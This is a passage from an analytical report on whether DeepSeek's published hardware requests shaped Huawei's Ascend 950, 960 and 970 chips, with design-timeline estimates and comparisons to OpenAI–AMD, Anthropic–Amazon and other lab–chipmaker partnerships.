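Huawei's plans for later chips come closer to the recommended balance. In Xu's 2025 plan, 15,488 Ascend 960 chips would share 34 petabytes per second of bandwidth, or about 2.2 terabytes per second each. The 960 would have twice the computing power of the 950 but only 10% more bandwidth. The 970 would double the 960's bandwidth and computing power, and would still have about three times the bandwidth given by DeepSeek's formula. Huawei announced these targets seven months before DeepSeek published the advice.

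Huawei had its own reasons for the extra bandwidth, since it planned its network around an in-house model, a mixture of experts with about 2 trillion parameters. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 97% of that model's training traffic came from splitting individual layers and long texts across chips, and only 1.5% passed between experts. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual layers when it trained V3, partly because its Nvidia chips had slow links, so the two companies needed different things from a network.

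### The 4,096-chip supernode

The Ascend 960 supernode uses light to carry data between cabinets. High-speed electrical signals weaken quickly with distance, and Xu said copper cables could connect two cabinets at most. Optical systems usually convert between electrical and optical signals in a small plug-in module at the edge of a circuit board. Huawei's new part, Hi-ONE, does this close to the chip, so the electrical signal travels a shorter distance.

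According to Lockwood, 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules. At the rates he lists, both sets have almost the same total capacity, about 40,000 terabits per second, so the main benefit is having far fewer parts to power and maintain. 李 reported Huawei's claim that the system will run twice as long between failures and be available 99.8% of the time.

DeepSeek's 2025 list recommended co-packaged optics, a related technique that puts the optical parts in the same package as the chip. 王 (2026) explained in *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布 昇腾960超节点将采用NPO光引擎* that co-packaged parts perform best, but operators usually can't replace a broken optical part on its own, while Huawei's near-packaged design allows this with some loss of performance.

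王 also reported a minimum round trip of 2 microseconds between chips. That is shorter than a one-way trip in DeepSeek's InfiniBand tests, and it could help with the slow signals that DeepSeek complained about in 2026. But the figure is the maker's best case for a system that is not yet on sale.

### Request by request

In the table, "undisclosed" means that Xu's speech, Huawei's developer and product pages and Lockwood's summary don't establish whether Ascend chips include what DeepSeek requested. Other Huawei documents, such as the full UnifiedBus specification, may do so.

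| DeepSeek's request | Verdict | What Huawei has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factors inside the matrix unit | Present | The 950 supports MXFP8 and MXFP4 at full speed |
| More precise FP8 sums | Undisclosed | Formats and peak rates only |
| Conversion to FP8 while data moves | Partly present | FixPipe converts results as they leave the matrix core |
| Faster multiplication of FP4 by FP8 | Undisclosed | No rate for mixed formats |
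| A separate unit for communication | Present | The CCU |
| One network for the whole cluster | Partly present | Shared addresses within a supernode |
| Hardware that keeps writes in order | Undisclosed | Chips can write to each other's memory, but the order is not described |
| Faster signals between chips | Partly present | A claimed round trip of 2 microseconds in the 960 supernode |
| No more bandwidth than the arithmetic needs | Absent | The 950 has about six times as much |
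| Links that recover from faults | Present | Retransmission of lost data and spare optical paths |
| Detection of wrong calculations | Undisclosed | Protection for data in memory and on links, but none described for arithmetic |
| Traffic priorities and faster links to the main processor | Partly present | Processors connect through UnifiedBus; no description of priorities |
| Compression circuits for communication | Undisclosed | No description |
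| Optical parts in the chip's package | Partly present | Hi-ONE sits near the chip |
| Memory on top of the processor, or wafer-sized chips | Absent | Separate memory stacks beside ordinary dies |
| More headroom in the power supply | Undisclosed | 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 chips, but no power figure for the 950DT |

An "absent" verdict doesn't mean Huawei turned DeepSeek down. The advice on bandwidth, for example, came out after the 950PR had gone on sale.

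### Does a match show influence?

A match would be good evidence of influence if few other companies wanted the feature and Huawei had no earlier plan for it. None of the three features marked "present" meets both conditions.

Huawei had a strong reason to support the MX formats whether or not DeepSeek asked for them. The formats belong to an open standard that Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support. Developers increasingly publish models in such formats, and Huawei wants those models to run on Ascend without conversion.

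The communication unit is a slightly better candidate because it addresses one of DeepSeek's most specific complaints. But the idea did not originate with DeepSeek, whose 2024 list mentioned SHARP, an existing Nvidia technology that does some of this communication work in the network. Any large customer would also prefer to use its cores for arithmetic rather than communication.

Links that recover from faults are even less distinctive, because every buyer of a large cluster needs protection against link failures. Liao and colleagues pointed out that in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, a link fails about every half hour even if each link lasts five years on average.

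Huawei could also learn what DeepSeek's models needed without hearing from DeepSeek. Xu said that after R1 came out in January 2025, Huawei's cloud business worked around the clock to serve users of DeepSeek's models, and its research teams worked until the end of April to help the 910B and 910C keep up. Those teams must have seen which operations were slow. Xu also said that customers and partners had been making requests about Ascend chips for several years. By then, more than 20 customers had bought 384-chip supernodes.

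Some of DeepSeek's requests are more unusual, so their appearance in Ascend chips would be stronger evidence of its influence. They include Region Acquire/Release, a mechanism for keeping writes in order, and faster multiplication of FP4 by FP8. Huawei has disclosed neither feature, but this is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's influence because Huawei's public descriptions leave out many details of this kind.

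DeepSeek may also have made private requests that never appeared in its lists. It might have asked for finer memory access, for example, because it was developing sparse attention at the time. But a request would probably have had to come early to affect a chip's design, because chipmakers fix most features long before a chip goes on sale.

### When can a customer still change a chip?

Architects first spend roughly six months to a year choosing a large accelerator's number formats, cores, memory system and links. Engineers then describe the circuits in code, test them in simulation and lay them out on silicon. This usually takes another 12 to 18 months and ends with tape-out.

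The factory needs three or four months to make the first chips. Engineers then test them, correct faults and prepare for volume production, which takes another three to six months if all goes well. If they find a serious fault, they have to revise the design. A revision that changes only the wiring between transistors may add a few months, while a deeper change takes much longer.

Huawei has not published its own schedule, so the last two columns of the table are inferred from rough industry norms. A chip's architecture is typically fixed 18 to 28 months before launch, and tape-out comes 6 to 10 months before. The table counts back from Huawei's launch dates, using the middle of the quarter where Huawei has given no exact date.

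| Chip | Launch | Architecture fixed | Tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | March 2026 | November 2023 to September 2024 | May to September 2025 |
| 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | October 2024 to August 2025 | April to August 2026 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | April 2025 to February 2026 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| 970, if it launches in early 2028 | First quarter of 2028 | October 2025 to August 2026 | April to August 2027 |
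| 970, if it launches in late 2028 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | July 2026 to May 2027 | January to May 2028 |

Public evidence supports the early date for the 950. In March 2025, Liao and colleagues described an accelerator with 72 UnifiedBus lanes and a network of up to about 8,000 chips, and wrote that Huawei had already designed and manufactured the components. They didn't name the accelerator, but the 950 has the same number of lanes and its full supernode has 8,192 chips. If it was the 950 or a test version of it, DeepSeek's first list came out only three months before Huawei had working hardware, which is far too late to add a communication unit or a new number format.

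Whether a DeepSeek request could have influenced the 960DT depends on when it was made. The December 2024 list and any private advice from the R2 visit in 2025 could have reached Huawei's architects in time. By September 2025, Xu had announced the chip's main specifications. A year later, Huawei's Wang Tao said that the 960 series had completed its development preparations early, according to 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会：昇腾960芯片提前研发就绪，超节点将采用NPO技术*. He may not have meant tape-out, but a chip due in the first quarter of 2027 must have been taped out by then or been very close to it.

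#### What changed between the two roadmaps?

Two of the 960's figures rose between September 2025 and September 2026. Xu had promised memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, twice that of the 950DT, and Li reported 9.6 terabytes per second for the 960DT. Xu had also promised 4 PFLOPS in FP4, and the 960PR is now due to reach 8 PFLOPS.

Memory comes in separate stacks, so Huawei could have raised the bandwidth fairly late by fitting faster stacks, if the processor's memory circuits could handle them. The higher FP4 rate probably needed a change to the matrix cores. It would help DeepSeek, which uses FP4 both for V4's experts and for the calculation that picks cache entries in long texts. By the estimates above, a request from DeepSeek in 2025 could still have affected the 960PR. But faster FP4 would help every company that processes long prompts, and Huawei may have planned two versions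 of the chip before it announced them.

#### What could DeepSeek's engineers still affect?

The answer depends on when they made their requests, and all of what follows is inference from the estimated dates.

In the first half of 2025, a DeepSeek engineer could have influenced the architecture of the 960, including its formats and core layout. The 950 was already close to tape-out, so Huawei might still have corrected a fault or adjusted a small detail but could not have added a major feature without a delay.

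By early 2026, Huawei could probably make only small changes to the 960DT, such as resizing a buffer. Its architects may still have been deciding parts of the 960PR's design, and they had probably started work on the 970.

From mid-2026, requests about the 950 and the 960DT could mostly affect things outside the silicon. Huawei can update firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, even after customers have installed the chip. The CCU runs instructions supplied by software, so engineers could also program it with new communication patterns within the limits of its hardware. Huawei can decide late how many chips to put in a supernode and how to connect, power and cool them. The 128-chip system that DeepSeek and Huawei announced in September 2026 is consistent with requests made at this stage. A later revision of a chip could fix a fault that DeepSeek had found, but it would rarely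 add a new function.

A request made in late 2026 could change the core design of the 970 at the earliest, and only if Huawei launches that chip towards the end of 2028. Xu originally planned to launch it in the fourth quarter of that year, and he said in September 2025 that Huawei was still working out some of its specifications. Huawei now gives only the year. If Huawei releases one generation a year, counting from the earlier date of the 960DT, the 970 could arrive in early 2028, and its architecture would have been fixed by about August 2026. Large requests from the autumn of 2026 would then have to wait for the 980, planned for 2029.

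## How does this compare with other partnerships between AI labs and chipmakers?

AI labs often advise chipmakers on future products. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, openly credits OpenAI with helping to shape its current generation of accelerators, and Anthropic has announced similar work with Amazon. DeepSeek's reported advice to Huawei is therefore fairly ordinary, but DeepSeek has unusually few other suppliers to turn to, and the two companies have disclosed unusually little.

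Partnerships between AI labs and chipmakers can be compared by who owns the chip's design, where the engineers work, what money or shares change hands, how much of the supply the lab gets, and whether anyone has publicly traced a feature of the chip to the lab's request. The answers depend mostly on whether the lab belongs to the company that designs the chip, advises an outside chipmaker, or designs a chip itself.

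### Labs that belong to the chip's designer

Google has used its own accelerators, called TPUs, since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. It owns the design. Broadcom, an American company that helps customers turn chip designs into finished products, helped develop the TPU line, and in April 2026 Google extended that collaboration to 2031, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026). Google's AI researchers and chip architects work for the same company, so they need no supply contract or exchange of shares, and Google decides how many TPUs its researchers get.

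One feature of the TPU, the 16-bit number format BF16, clearly came from those researchers. It is named after Google Brain, the team that developed it, and DeepSeek also uses it. The older 16-bit format has five bits for the exponent and ten for the digits. Its smallest value above zero is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so many of the tiny corrections in training round to zero. The researchers knew that training tolerates imprecise numbers much better than numbers that have been rounded to zero, so BF16 has eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits. It can represent values down to about 10⁻³⁸.

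BF16 also saves space on the chip, because the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. Counting the leading digit, which neither format stores, a BF16 multiplier handles 8 by 8 digits and one for the older format handles 11 by 11, so the BF16 multiplier needs about half the area. Nvidia and other chipmakers later adopted BF16. Once a lab's idea has spread through the industry in this way, its presence in a chip is not evidence of who asked for it.

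Alibaba and Baidu have similar arrangements in China. Alibaba owns the chip designer T-Head and develops the Qwen models, and it said in January 2026 that it uses T-Head's Zhenwu chips to train and run Qwen. Baidu turned its Kunlun chip project into a separate company, Kunlunxin, in 2021 but kept a majority stake. In April 2025, Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips. Both chip units also sell to outside customers. Neither unit is known to have said that a particular circuit came from a request by its parent's model team.

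These two companies are awkward suppliers for DeepSeek because they also compete with it in models. If DeepSeek tuned its next model on T-Head's chips, it would reveal its plans to a competitor and pay that competitor. Huawei has models too, but its managers treat them as secondary. Cambricon and Hygon, which make chips but are not known for large models, would pose less of a conflict, but each ships fewer AI cards than T-Head, let alone Huawei.

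### Labs that advise an outside chipmaker

OpenAI's work with AMD is the best-documented case of a lab advising a chipmaker it doesn't own. AMD owns the design of its Instinct chips, but in June 2025 its chief executive, Lisa Su, called OpenAI a "very early design partner" for one of them, the MI450, according to CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*. She said OpenAI had given significant feedback on what the next generation of training and inference would require.

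Two remarks from that event suggest what the advice was like. Su recalled OpenAI's engineers asking for "lots and lots of flexibility" because models change so much. Engineers can make a chip flexible in many ways, so nobody could identify that request by inspecting the chip. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that when Su first told him the specifications AMD had in mind, he thought they sounded crazy and too big. AMD planned 432 GB of memory for each chip, three times as much as the Ascend 950DT has. Altman's story implies that AMD proposed the specifications and OpenAI reacted to them.

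AMD gave a fuller account of its work with OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI tells AMD how models are changing, where bottlenecks are appearing and what future workloads will need. AMD wrote that this feedback helped shape the MI400 generation, which includes the MI450, and was continuing for the MI500. Engineers from the two companies have worked "side by side" on hardware, software and whole systems, although AMD did not say where. OpenAI had also been using AMD's new 72-chip Helios systems for several months before deployment. The companies work together on OpenAI's kernel languages, Triton and Gluon, much as DeepSeek and Huawei do on TileLang.

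AMD's wording about OpenAI's role is very close to that of The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*, but "shape" has a broad meaning. After more than a year of publicity about the partnership, AMD has described a steady flow of advice but has not named a circuit, number format or memory size that it changed at OpenAI's request.

#### Shares for orders

In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy enough AMD chips to draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, across several chip generations (OpenAI, 2025). In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. OpenAI can use the first part of the warrant when it deploys the first gigawatt, and the rest as its purchases grow. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

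AMD has begun to record the cost of the warrants it gave OpenAI and Meta. In the third quarter of 2026, this non-cash cost was $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share, according to Colliander (2026) in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*. Those figures imply that AMD has about 1.66 billion shares, so OpenAI's warrant is equal to nearly a tenth of that number. Colliander reported that OpenAI and Meta could together own about a sixth of AMD if both met all their conditions.

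The published terms reward OpenAI for deploying chips and include nothing about design advice. Su had already described OpenAI as a design partner four months before the deal. AMD was evidently willing to take OpenAI's advice without giving it a warrant, so the lack of any reported exchange of shares between DeepSeek and Huawei is not evidence against the claim that DeepSeek advises on design.

Deployment is at an early stage. OpenAI expected to start bringing Helios systems online in the second half of 2026 through several data-centre operators. In November, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that one of them, TensorWave, will supply 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, less than half of the first gigawatt. OpenAI's share of AMD's total output is not public, but OpenAI has no exclusive claim to that output. In July, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of MI450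 chips and to invest up to $5 billion in the lab, according to James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*.

#### Anthropic and Trainium

Amazon owns the design of Trainium, its AI accelerator, through its chip unit, Annapurna Labs. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it was working with Annapurna to develop future Trainium chips. Anthropic's engineers were also writing low-level kernels for the existing chips and contributing to Amazon's software. Amazon doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion at the same time.

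Amazon and Anthropic said their engineers worked closely together, but they did not say where or name any feature that Anthropic had requested. By October 2025, Amazon had built a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, three times the number of Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia.

Anthropic does not rely on Amazon alone for chips. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and James reported that it was already using AMD's MI355X before it ordered the MI450. If Amazon ignored a request for the next Trainium, Anthropic could move some of its work to another chip.

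#### iFlytek and Huawei

Huawei had worked this way with another Chinese lab, iFlytek, before DeepSeek. iFlytek, a Hefei company known for speech recognition, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019 and began building large language models after ChatGPT came out. In August 2023 its chair, Liu Qingfeng, said that three Huawei board members had joined a special team working at iFlytek. That October the companies announced Feixing-1, a computing platform on which iFlytek trained its Spark models with Ascend chips.

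Huawei kept ownership of the chips. The companies have not disclosed any equity deal or how much of the Ascend supply iFlytek gets. Their publicly known work was support engineering for existing chips, and no Ascend feature has been publicly traced to iFlytek. Huawei was already sending people to iFlytek nearly two years before it sent a team to help DeepSeek with R2, so the team's reported stay at DeepSeek looks more like Huawei's normal treatment of an important customer than a new kind of partnership.

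### Labs that design their own chips

OpenAI also has its own accelerator, Jalapeño, which is for inference only. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it designed the chip, Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, contributed the boards and racks. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also reported that OpenAI did the core design. OpenAI's hardware team worked closely with its researchers, and the companies announced no exchange of shares.

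OpenAI has no plans to offer the chip to others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But The Decoder reported that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of the chips. Both can be true if Microsoft buys them to run OpenAI's models, which would fit the June announcement that named Microsoft among the partners whose data centres will house them.

#### Features traced to the lab

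OpenAI designed Jalapeño, so it can explain why the chip is built as it is. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) connects several features to the lab's experience of serving models. Software can control exactly where the KV cache is stored, which keeps the data close to the cores that use it. The network is large enough to keep a whole workload within one connected system, and a single type of chip handles both prefill and decode.

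OpenAI chose one chip for both reading prompts and writing answers, while Huawei sells a separate chip for each stage. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) explained OpenAI's choice in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis. The balance between the two stages changes through the day and as people use models differently. With two fixed groups of chips, one can sit idle while requests queue for the other. Sending the KV cache between the groups also takes time and power. Separate groups can still be better when demand is large and predictable.

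In DeepSeek's published test on Ascend 950 chips, only 2.8% of the input tokens needed prefill. An operator who had bought prefill chips expecting half the input to be new would have had far too many. DeepSeek might therefore have good reason to ask Huawei for a chip better balanced between prefill and decode, but nobody has reported such a request.

Jalapeño also shares two features with the hardware DeepSeek uses. Its matrix unit supports the MX number formats, and its racks hold 128 chips, the same number as the supernode that DeepSeek and Huawei are developing. OpenAI's engineers chose these features for a chip unrelated to Huawei, which is another reason not to treat them as a sign of DeepSeek's influence when they appear in an Ascend system.

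#### How quickly can a lab produce a chip?

OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The shorter figure probably leaves out hiring and early planning. OpenAI planned to install a limited number of systems by the end of 2026, and most of its 2027 production is scheduled for the end of that year. Even on this very fast schedule, OpenAI needs more than three years from its first hires to produce chips in large numbers.

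OpenAI used its own models to speed up the design. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI credited AI with shrinking the matrix unit by 10% and the vector circuits by 8%. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was applying the same approach to AMD's hardware. A lab can now offer a chipmaker finished circuit improvements as well as a list of requests, though DeepSeek is not reported to have offered Huawei such improvements.

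If Huawei designed chips as fast as OpenAI, it could accept large requests later than industry norms suggest. This might help with the 970, but it would not help with a late request for the 960DT, because faster design does little to shorten the work after tape-out. OpenAI still needed about a year between tape-out and its first planned deployments.

A lab can also learn from its first working chips. OpenAI has already sent a revised version of its Jalapeño chip to the factory. Shan and colleagues reported that the new version does about 25% more work per watt and has much better tools for tracing how a program runs, probably because of what engineers learned from the first one.

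#### Anthropic and Samsung

Anthropic is at a much earlier stage. On 2 July 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab had not committed to a design. Twelve days later, *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* (Zafar, 2026) relayed a claim that Samsung had already won the manufacturing contract. These reports may both be right, because a customer can reserve factory capacity before its design is finished.

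Anthropic confirmed in August that it wanted to build up its own chip design effort, according to Axios. *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) describes the planned chip as one for inference and still attributes Samsung's role to reports. Samsung would manufacture a chip for a customer, whereas Huawei designs the Ascend and sells it under its own name. Until the chip is finished, nobody can trace any of its features to Anthropic.

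### DeepSeek's plans for its own chip

DeepSeek was also developing its own chip, an accelerator for inference, Reuters reported in July 2026 in a story carried by CTech. The report cited three people familiar with the matter. The project was still at an early stage, and DeepSeek was talking to chip design firms, factories and memory suppliers. The lab declined to comment.

If the project succeeds, DeepSeek will depend less on Huawei for inference, but it will still need Huawei or Nvidia for training, which is harder for a new chip to take over. The effect on Huawei's sales could still be large. The 160,000 inference chips that TechNode reported for Inner Mongolia are equal to about a fifth of all the AI cards Huawei shipped in 2025, and DeepSeek's own chip could eventually replace orders of this kind.

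One of the sources dated the start of DeepSeek's chip project to about mid-2025. At OpenAI's pace, DeepSeek would reach tape-out around the end of 2026 and large-scale production around the end of 2028. But DeepSeek is still choosing design partners and factories a year into the work, so it is probably moving more slowly than OpenAI did.

DeepSeek also faces obstacles that OpenAI does not. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Jalapeño with one of its most advanced processes, and the chip uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. US rules prevent Chinese chip designers from using the most advanced foreign factories and limit China's access to high-bandwidth memory. Huawei says it has developed its own memory for the 950 chips, but DeepSeek would have to find a supplier. If DeepSeek used the same Chinese factories as Huawei, the two companies would compete for production capacity.

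Money is another constraint. Developing a competitive chip usually takes years and billions of dollars, according to the Reuters report. DeepSeek was planning to raise $7 billion in its first funding from outside investors, and a chip project could take a large share of that.

The project therefore shows that DeepSeek is uncomfortable with its dependence on Huawei, but the project can't end that dependence for several years. It may help sooner in negotiations, because a customer with its own chip team can judge whether a supplier's prices and technical excuses are reasonable, and can threaten more credibly to buy less. Huawei seems willing to keep cooperating despite the project. Two months after the story appeared, DeepSeek announced that the companies were working together on the 128-chip supernode.

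Like OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek chose inference for its first chip while continuing to buy accelerators from others. Inference is easier to start with because it needs fewer kernels than training and tolerates breakdowns better.

### What is unusual about DeepSeek and Huawei?

Most of the reported arrangement has a precedent. OpenAI advises AMD on the design of future chips, Huawei has placed staff at iFlytek, and several labs get early access to hardware and help write the software for it. Labs also commonly work closely with chipmakers while competing with them. OpenAI, for example, is developing the second and third generations of its own chip, Jalapeño.

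DeepSeek has much less choice of chips than OpenAI or Anthropic because of pressure from the US and Chinese governments. OpenAI can choose between Nvidia, AMD and its own chip, and has also signed a deal with the chip startup Cerebras. Anthropic uses chips from at least three companies. DeepSeek therefore has more to gain than an American lab from improving its main supplier's next chip, but less power to insist on a change.

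Huawei also needs DeepSeek more than its market share would suggest. AMD can point to OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as evidence that its chips suit frontier models. Huawei has many large customers, but its best advertisement would be a leading model trained on Ascend from the start. DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose success would attract the most attention abroad, which gives it some influence over Huawei even if it couldn't switch to another chipmaker.

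If Huawei is allocating most of its 960DT chips to DeepSeek, as reported, that would be unusual for a supplier the lab doesn't own. Amazon built a very large Trainium cluster for Anthropic, but Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. Huawei is not reported to have received shares in DeepSeek or paid for its advice. The allocation would be closer to normal practice if it covers only the first batch, since chipmakers often give early units to a customer that can find faults quickly.

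DeepSeek and Huawei are also unusually quiet by American standards. OpenAI's executives have praised AMD's future chips on stage, and both companies promote their part in the work. DeepSeek has acknowledged joint work on software and a supernode, but neither it nor Huawei has confirmed that DeepSeek influences the chips. They may want to avoid attention from American regulators, or there may be less to announce than the October report implied.

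DeepSeek has been more open than American labs about what it wants from chip designers. It has published detailed lists of requests, with the measurements behind some of them, whereas OpenAI's advice to AMD is known mainly from executives' general remarks. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of recognising one of DeepSeek's requests in a finished chip, if Huawei publishes enough detail about the chip.

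### Benefits and costs of a close tie

Working with a chipmaker mainly helps a lab remove bottlenecks that software can't, such as the limit that DeepSeek's attention kernel has nearly reached on the Ascend 950. But a single request may not achieve much. Even the communication unit that DeepSeek proposed after using the H800 could bring a gain of at most 18%, while Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 in sparse attention is roughly threefold. Good advice can narrow that gap, but better manufacturing and more silicon would probably help more.

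Close collaboration between a lab and a chipmaker also gets software ready sooner. Shan and colleagues found that OpenAI produced strong results on Jalapeño within three months of receiving working chips. They argued that its software had progressed faster than the software for Nvidia's Rubin, which taped out a month earlier. This comparison is limited because the tests used short conversations, which are easier to optimise for than long sessions with agents, and because OpenAI supplied the figures, although the analysts watched the tests in its laboratory. DeepSeek and Huawei can get much of the same benefit by sharing early hardware and unreleased models, without changing the chip.

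#### A chip fitted too closely to one lab

Designing a chip for one lab is risky because the lab's models may change in the roughly two years between the choice of architecture and the chip's launch. DeepSeek's V3, for example, sends each token to at most four servers. If Huawei had built that limit into a chip, the circuit would have been useless for V4, which came out 16 months after V3.

OpenAI's engineers presumably had this problem in mind when they asked AMD for flexibility, and they seem to have followed the same advice with Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues said it was a general inference chip, not one specialised for OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's tests, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three openly available models, including DeepSeek-R1. Against Nvidia's newer Rubin, which is a fairer comparison, Jalapeño did more work per megawatt but only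 about the same amount per dollar.

Other labs' models still needed extra work. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's attention method until it ran R1 for the benchmark. Its engineers used AI to get three models that were not in the original plan running well within two months. OpenAI also reported that Jalapeño had a larger advantage on OpenAI's own frontier models. It attributed this to the models' size and difficulty, but the advantage would also be larger if the chip fit OpenAI's models slightly better than it fit others.

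Tailoring a chip to DeepSeek's models is less risky for Huawei than tailoring it to a lab's secret models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and other large customers reportedly ordered Ascend chips to run V4, so a circuit that speeds up V4 would be useful to them too. The circuit would be less useful to a company training a very different model. DeepSeek's published requests are also mostly general, which further reduces the risk.

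#### Would other customers object?

Other buyers could object if Huawei used part of a chip for something only DeepSeek needs, or if it made them wait while DeepSeek got the first deliveries. They are more likely to object to the wait, because it would affect all of them, whatever models they run. If DeepSeek receives most of the early 960DTs, companies that ordered hundreds of thousands of the previous chips may have to use those for longer.

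No customer is known to have complained publicly. AMD's experience suggests that favouring one lab need not drive others away. Meta and Anthropic both compete with OpenAI, yet both agreed to buy large amounts of AMD's hardware after Su named OpenAI as a design partner. AMD also offered Meta a warrant and Anthropic an investment in return.

Huawei's customers have fewer foreign alternatives than AMD's, so they may put up with a longer wait. But Alibaba can make more use of chips from its subsidiary T-Head, Baidu can use its own Kunlun chips, and both can sell chips to companies unhappy with Huawei. Serving DeepSeek first could therefore strengthen Huawei's Chinese competitors, especially if 960DT production started slowly.

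#### Trade secrets

For the advice to be useful, the lab and the chipmaker have to tell each other about unreleased models and unannounced chips. Engineers who spend months in the other company's offices will also see and hear things that nobody meant to share.

Huawei probably has more to lose from a leak than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek publishes its models, its technical reports and much of its code, so it would mostly lose a few months' lead. Huawei's circuit designs, production problems and future prices stay secret for much longer, and DeepSeek now employs chip engineers who could use such information. AMD faces the same danger with OpenAI and has continued to share its plans, which suggests it considers the advice and the orders worth the risk.

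DeepSeek's main worry would be that its plans could reach Huawei's other customers. A Huawei engineer who learns at DeepSeek that a new form of attention needs faster access to scattered data could mention it while helping Alibaba or Tencent. When Huawei publishes a chip's specifications months before launch, competitors can also work out what kind of model would benefit from them, which can reveal what DeepSeek is planning. Companies usually limit these risks with confidentiality agreements and by keeping the teams that serve competing customers apart. DeepSeek and Huawei have not disclosed what precautions they take.

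### The partnerships side by side

The entries for DeepSeek and Huawei, DeepSeek's own chip and Samsung's role are based on news reports that the companies have not confirmed.

| Lab and chip | Who owns the design? | Where do engineers work? | Money or shares | Lab's supply | Feature traced to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and its TPU | Google, with help from Broadcom | Same company | None needed | Google decides, and also rents TPUs to others | BF16 |
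| Alibaba's Qwen team and T-Head | Alibaba | Same company | None needed | Alibaba decides, and also sells to others | None known |
| Baidu and Kunlun | Kunlunxin | Same corporate group | Baidu owns most of Kunlunxin | A cluster of 30,000 chips in 2025; others also buy | None known |
| OpenAI and AMD's MI450 | AMD | "Side by side"; location not given | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | 6 gigawatts over several generations; share of AMD's output unknown | None specific; OpenAI asked for flexibility |
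| Anthropic and Amazon's Trainium | Amazon | Close cooperation; location not given | Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024 | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025 | None known |
| iFlytek and Huawei's Ascend | Huawei | Huawei team at iFlytek in 2023 | None disclosed | Not disclosed | None known |
| OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño | OpenAI | OpenAI's hardware team, working with Broadcom | No shares announced | No sales to others planned, though Microsoft may buy 40% | Several, including one chip for prefill and decode |
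| Anthropic's planned chip, made by Samsung | Anthropic | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No chip yet | No chip yet |
| DeepSeek's own inference chip | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's growing chip team | Cost not disclosed | No chip yet | No chip yet |
| DeepSeek and Huawei's Ascend | Huawei | Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's offices | None reported | Most 960DTs, perhaps only of the first batch | None confirmed |

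## Can the collaboration give DeepSeek the training chips it needs?

Huawei can probably supply enough chips for DeepSeek to train another model of V4-Pro's size in 2027. About 10,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run in one to three months if they work reliably. Much larger models will be harder to train. Huawei lacks the memory and advanced factories to produce as much computing power as Nvidia, and DeepSeek's advice on chip design can't fix those shortages.

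### Conflicting plans

Bloomberg's early September report and STAR Market Daily's November report appear to contradict each other. Bloomberg's sources expected DeepSeek to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference and knew of no current plan to train on them. STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips.

The two reports may be about different chips. The 160,000 chips Bloomberg reported are for a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which could open in part in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Li wrote that V5 would be trained in 2027, so DeepSeek would have to do most or all of the training elsewhere. TechNode noted that the Ulanqab schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that the site exists.

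Liang's remarks suggest that he wanted to train on Ascend before November. The Information reported that he told investors he expected Huawei's first training chips as early as the fourth quarter. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of a leaked transcript, reports that he answered investors' questions for about four hours during a funding round in July. If he made the remark about training chips then, Bloomberg's sources either knew of a later change of plan or knew only about Ulanqab.

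In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek roughly 16,000 accelerators. DeepSeek has not published the transcript, but Bloomberg reported that the company paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak, which suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine.

Huawei sells the 950DT for both decode and training, so DeepSeek could also use a cluster it bought for one to do some of the other, provided the cluster's network is fast enough.

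### What has Huawei delivered?

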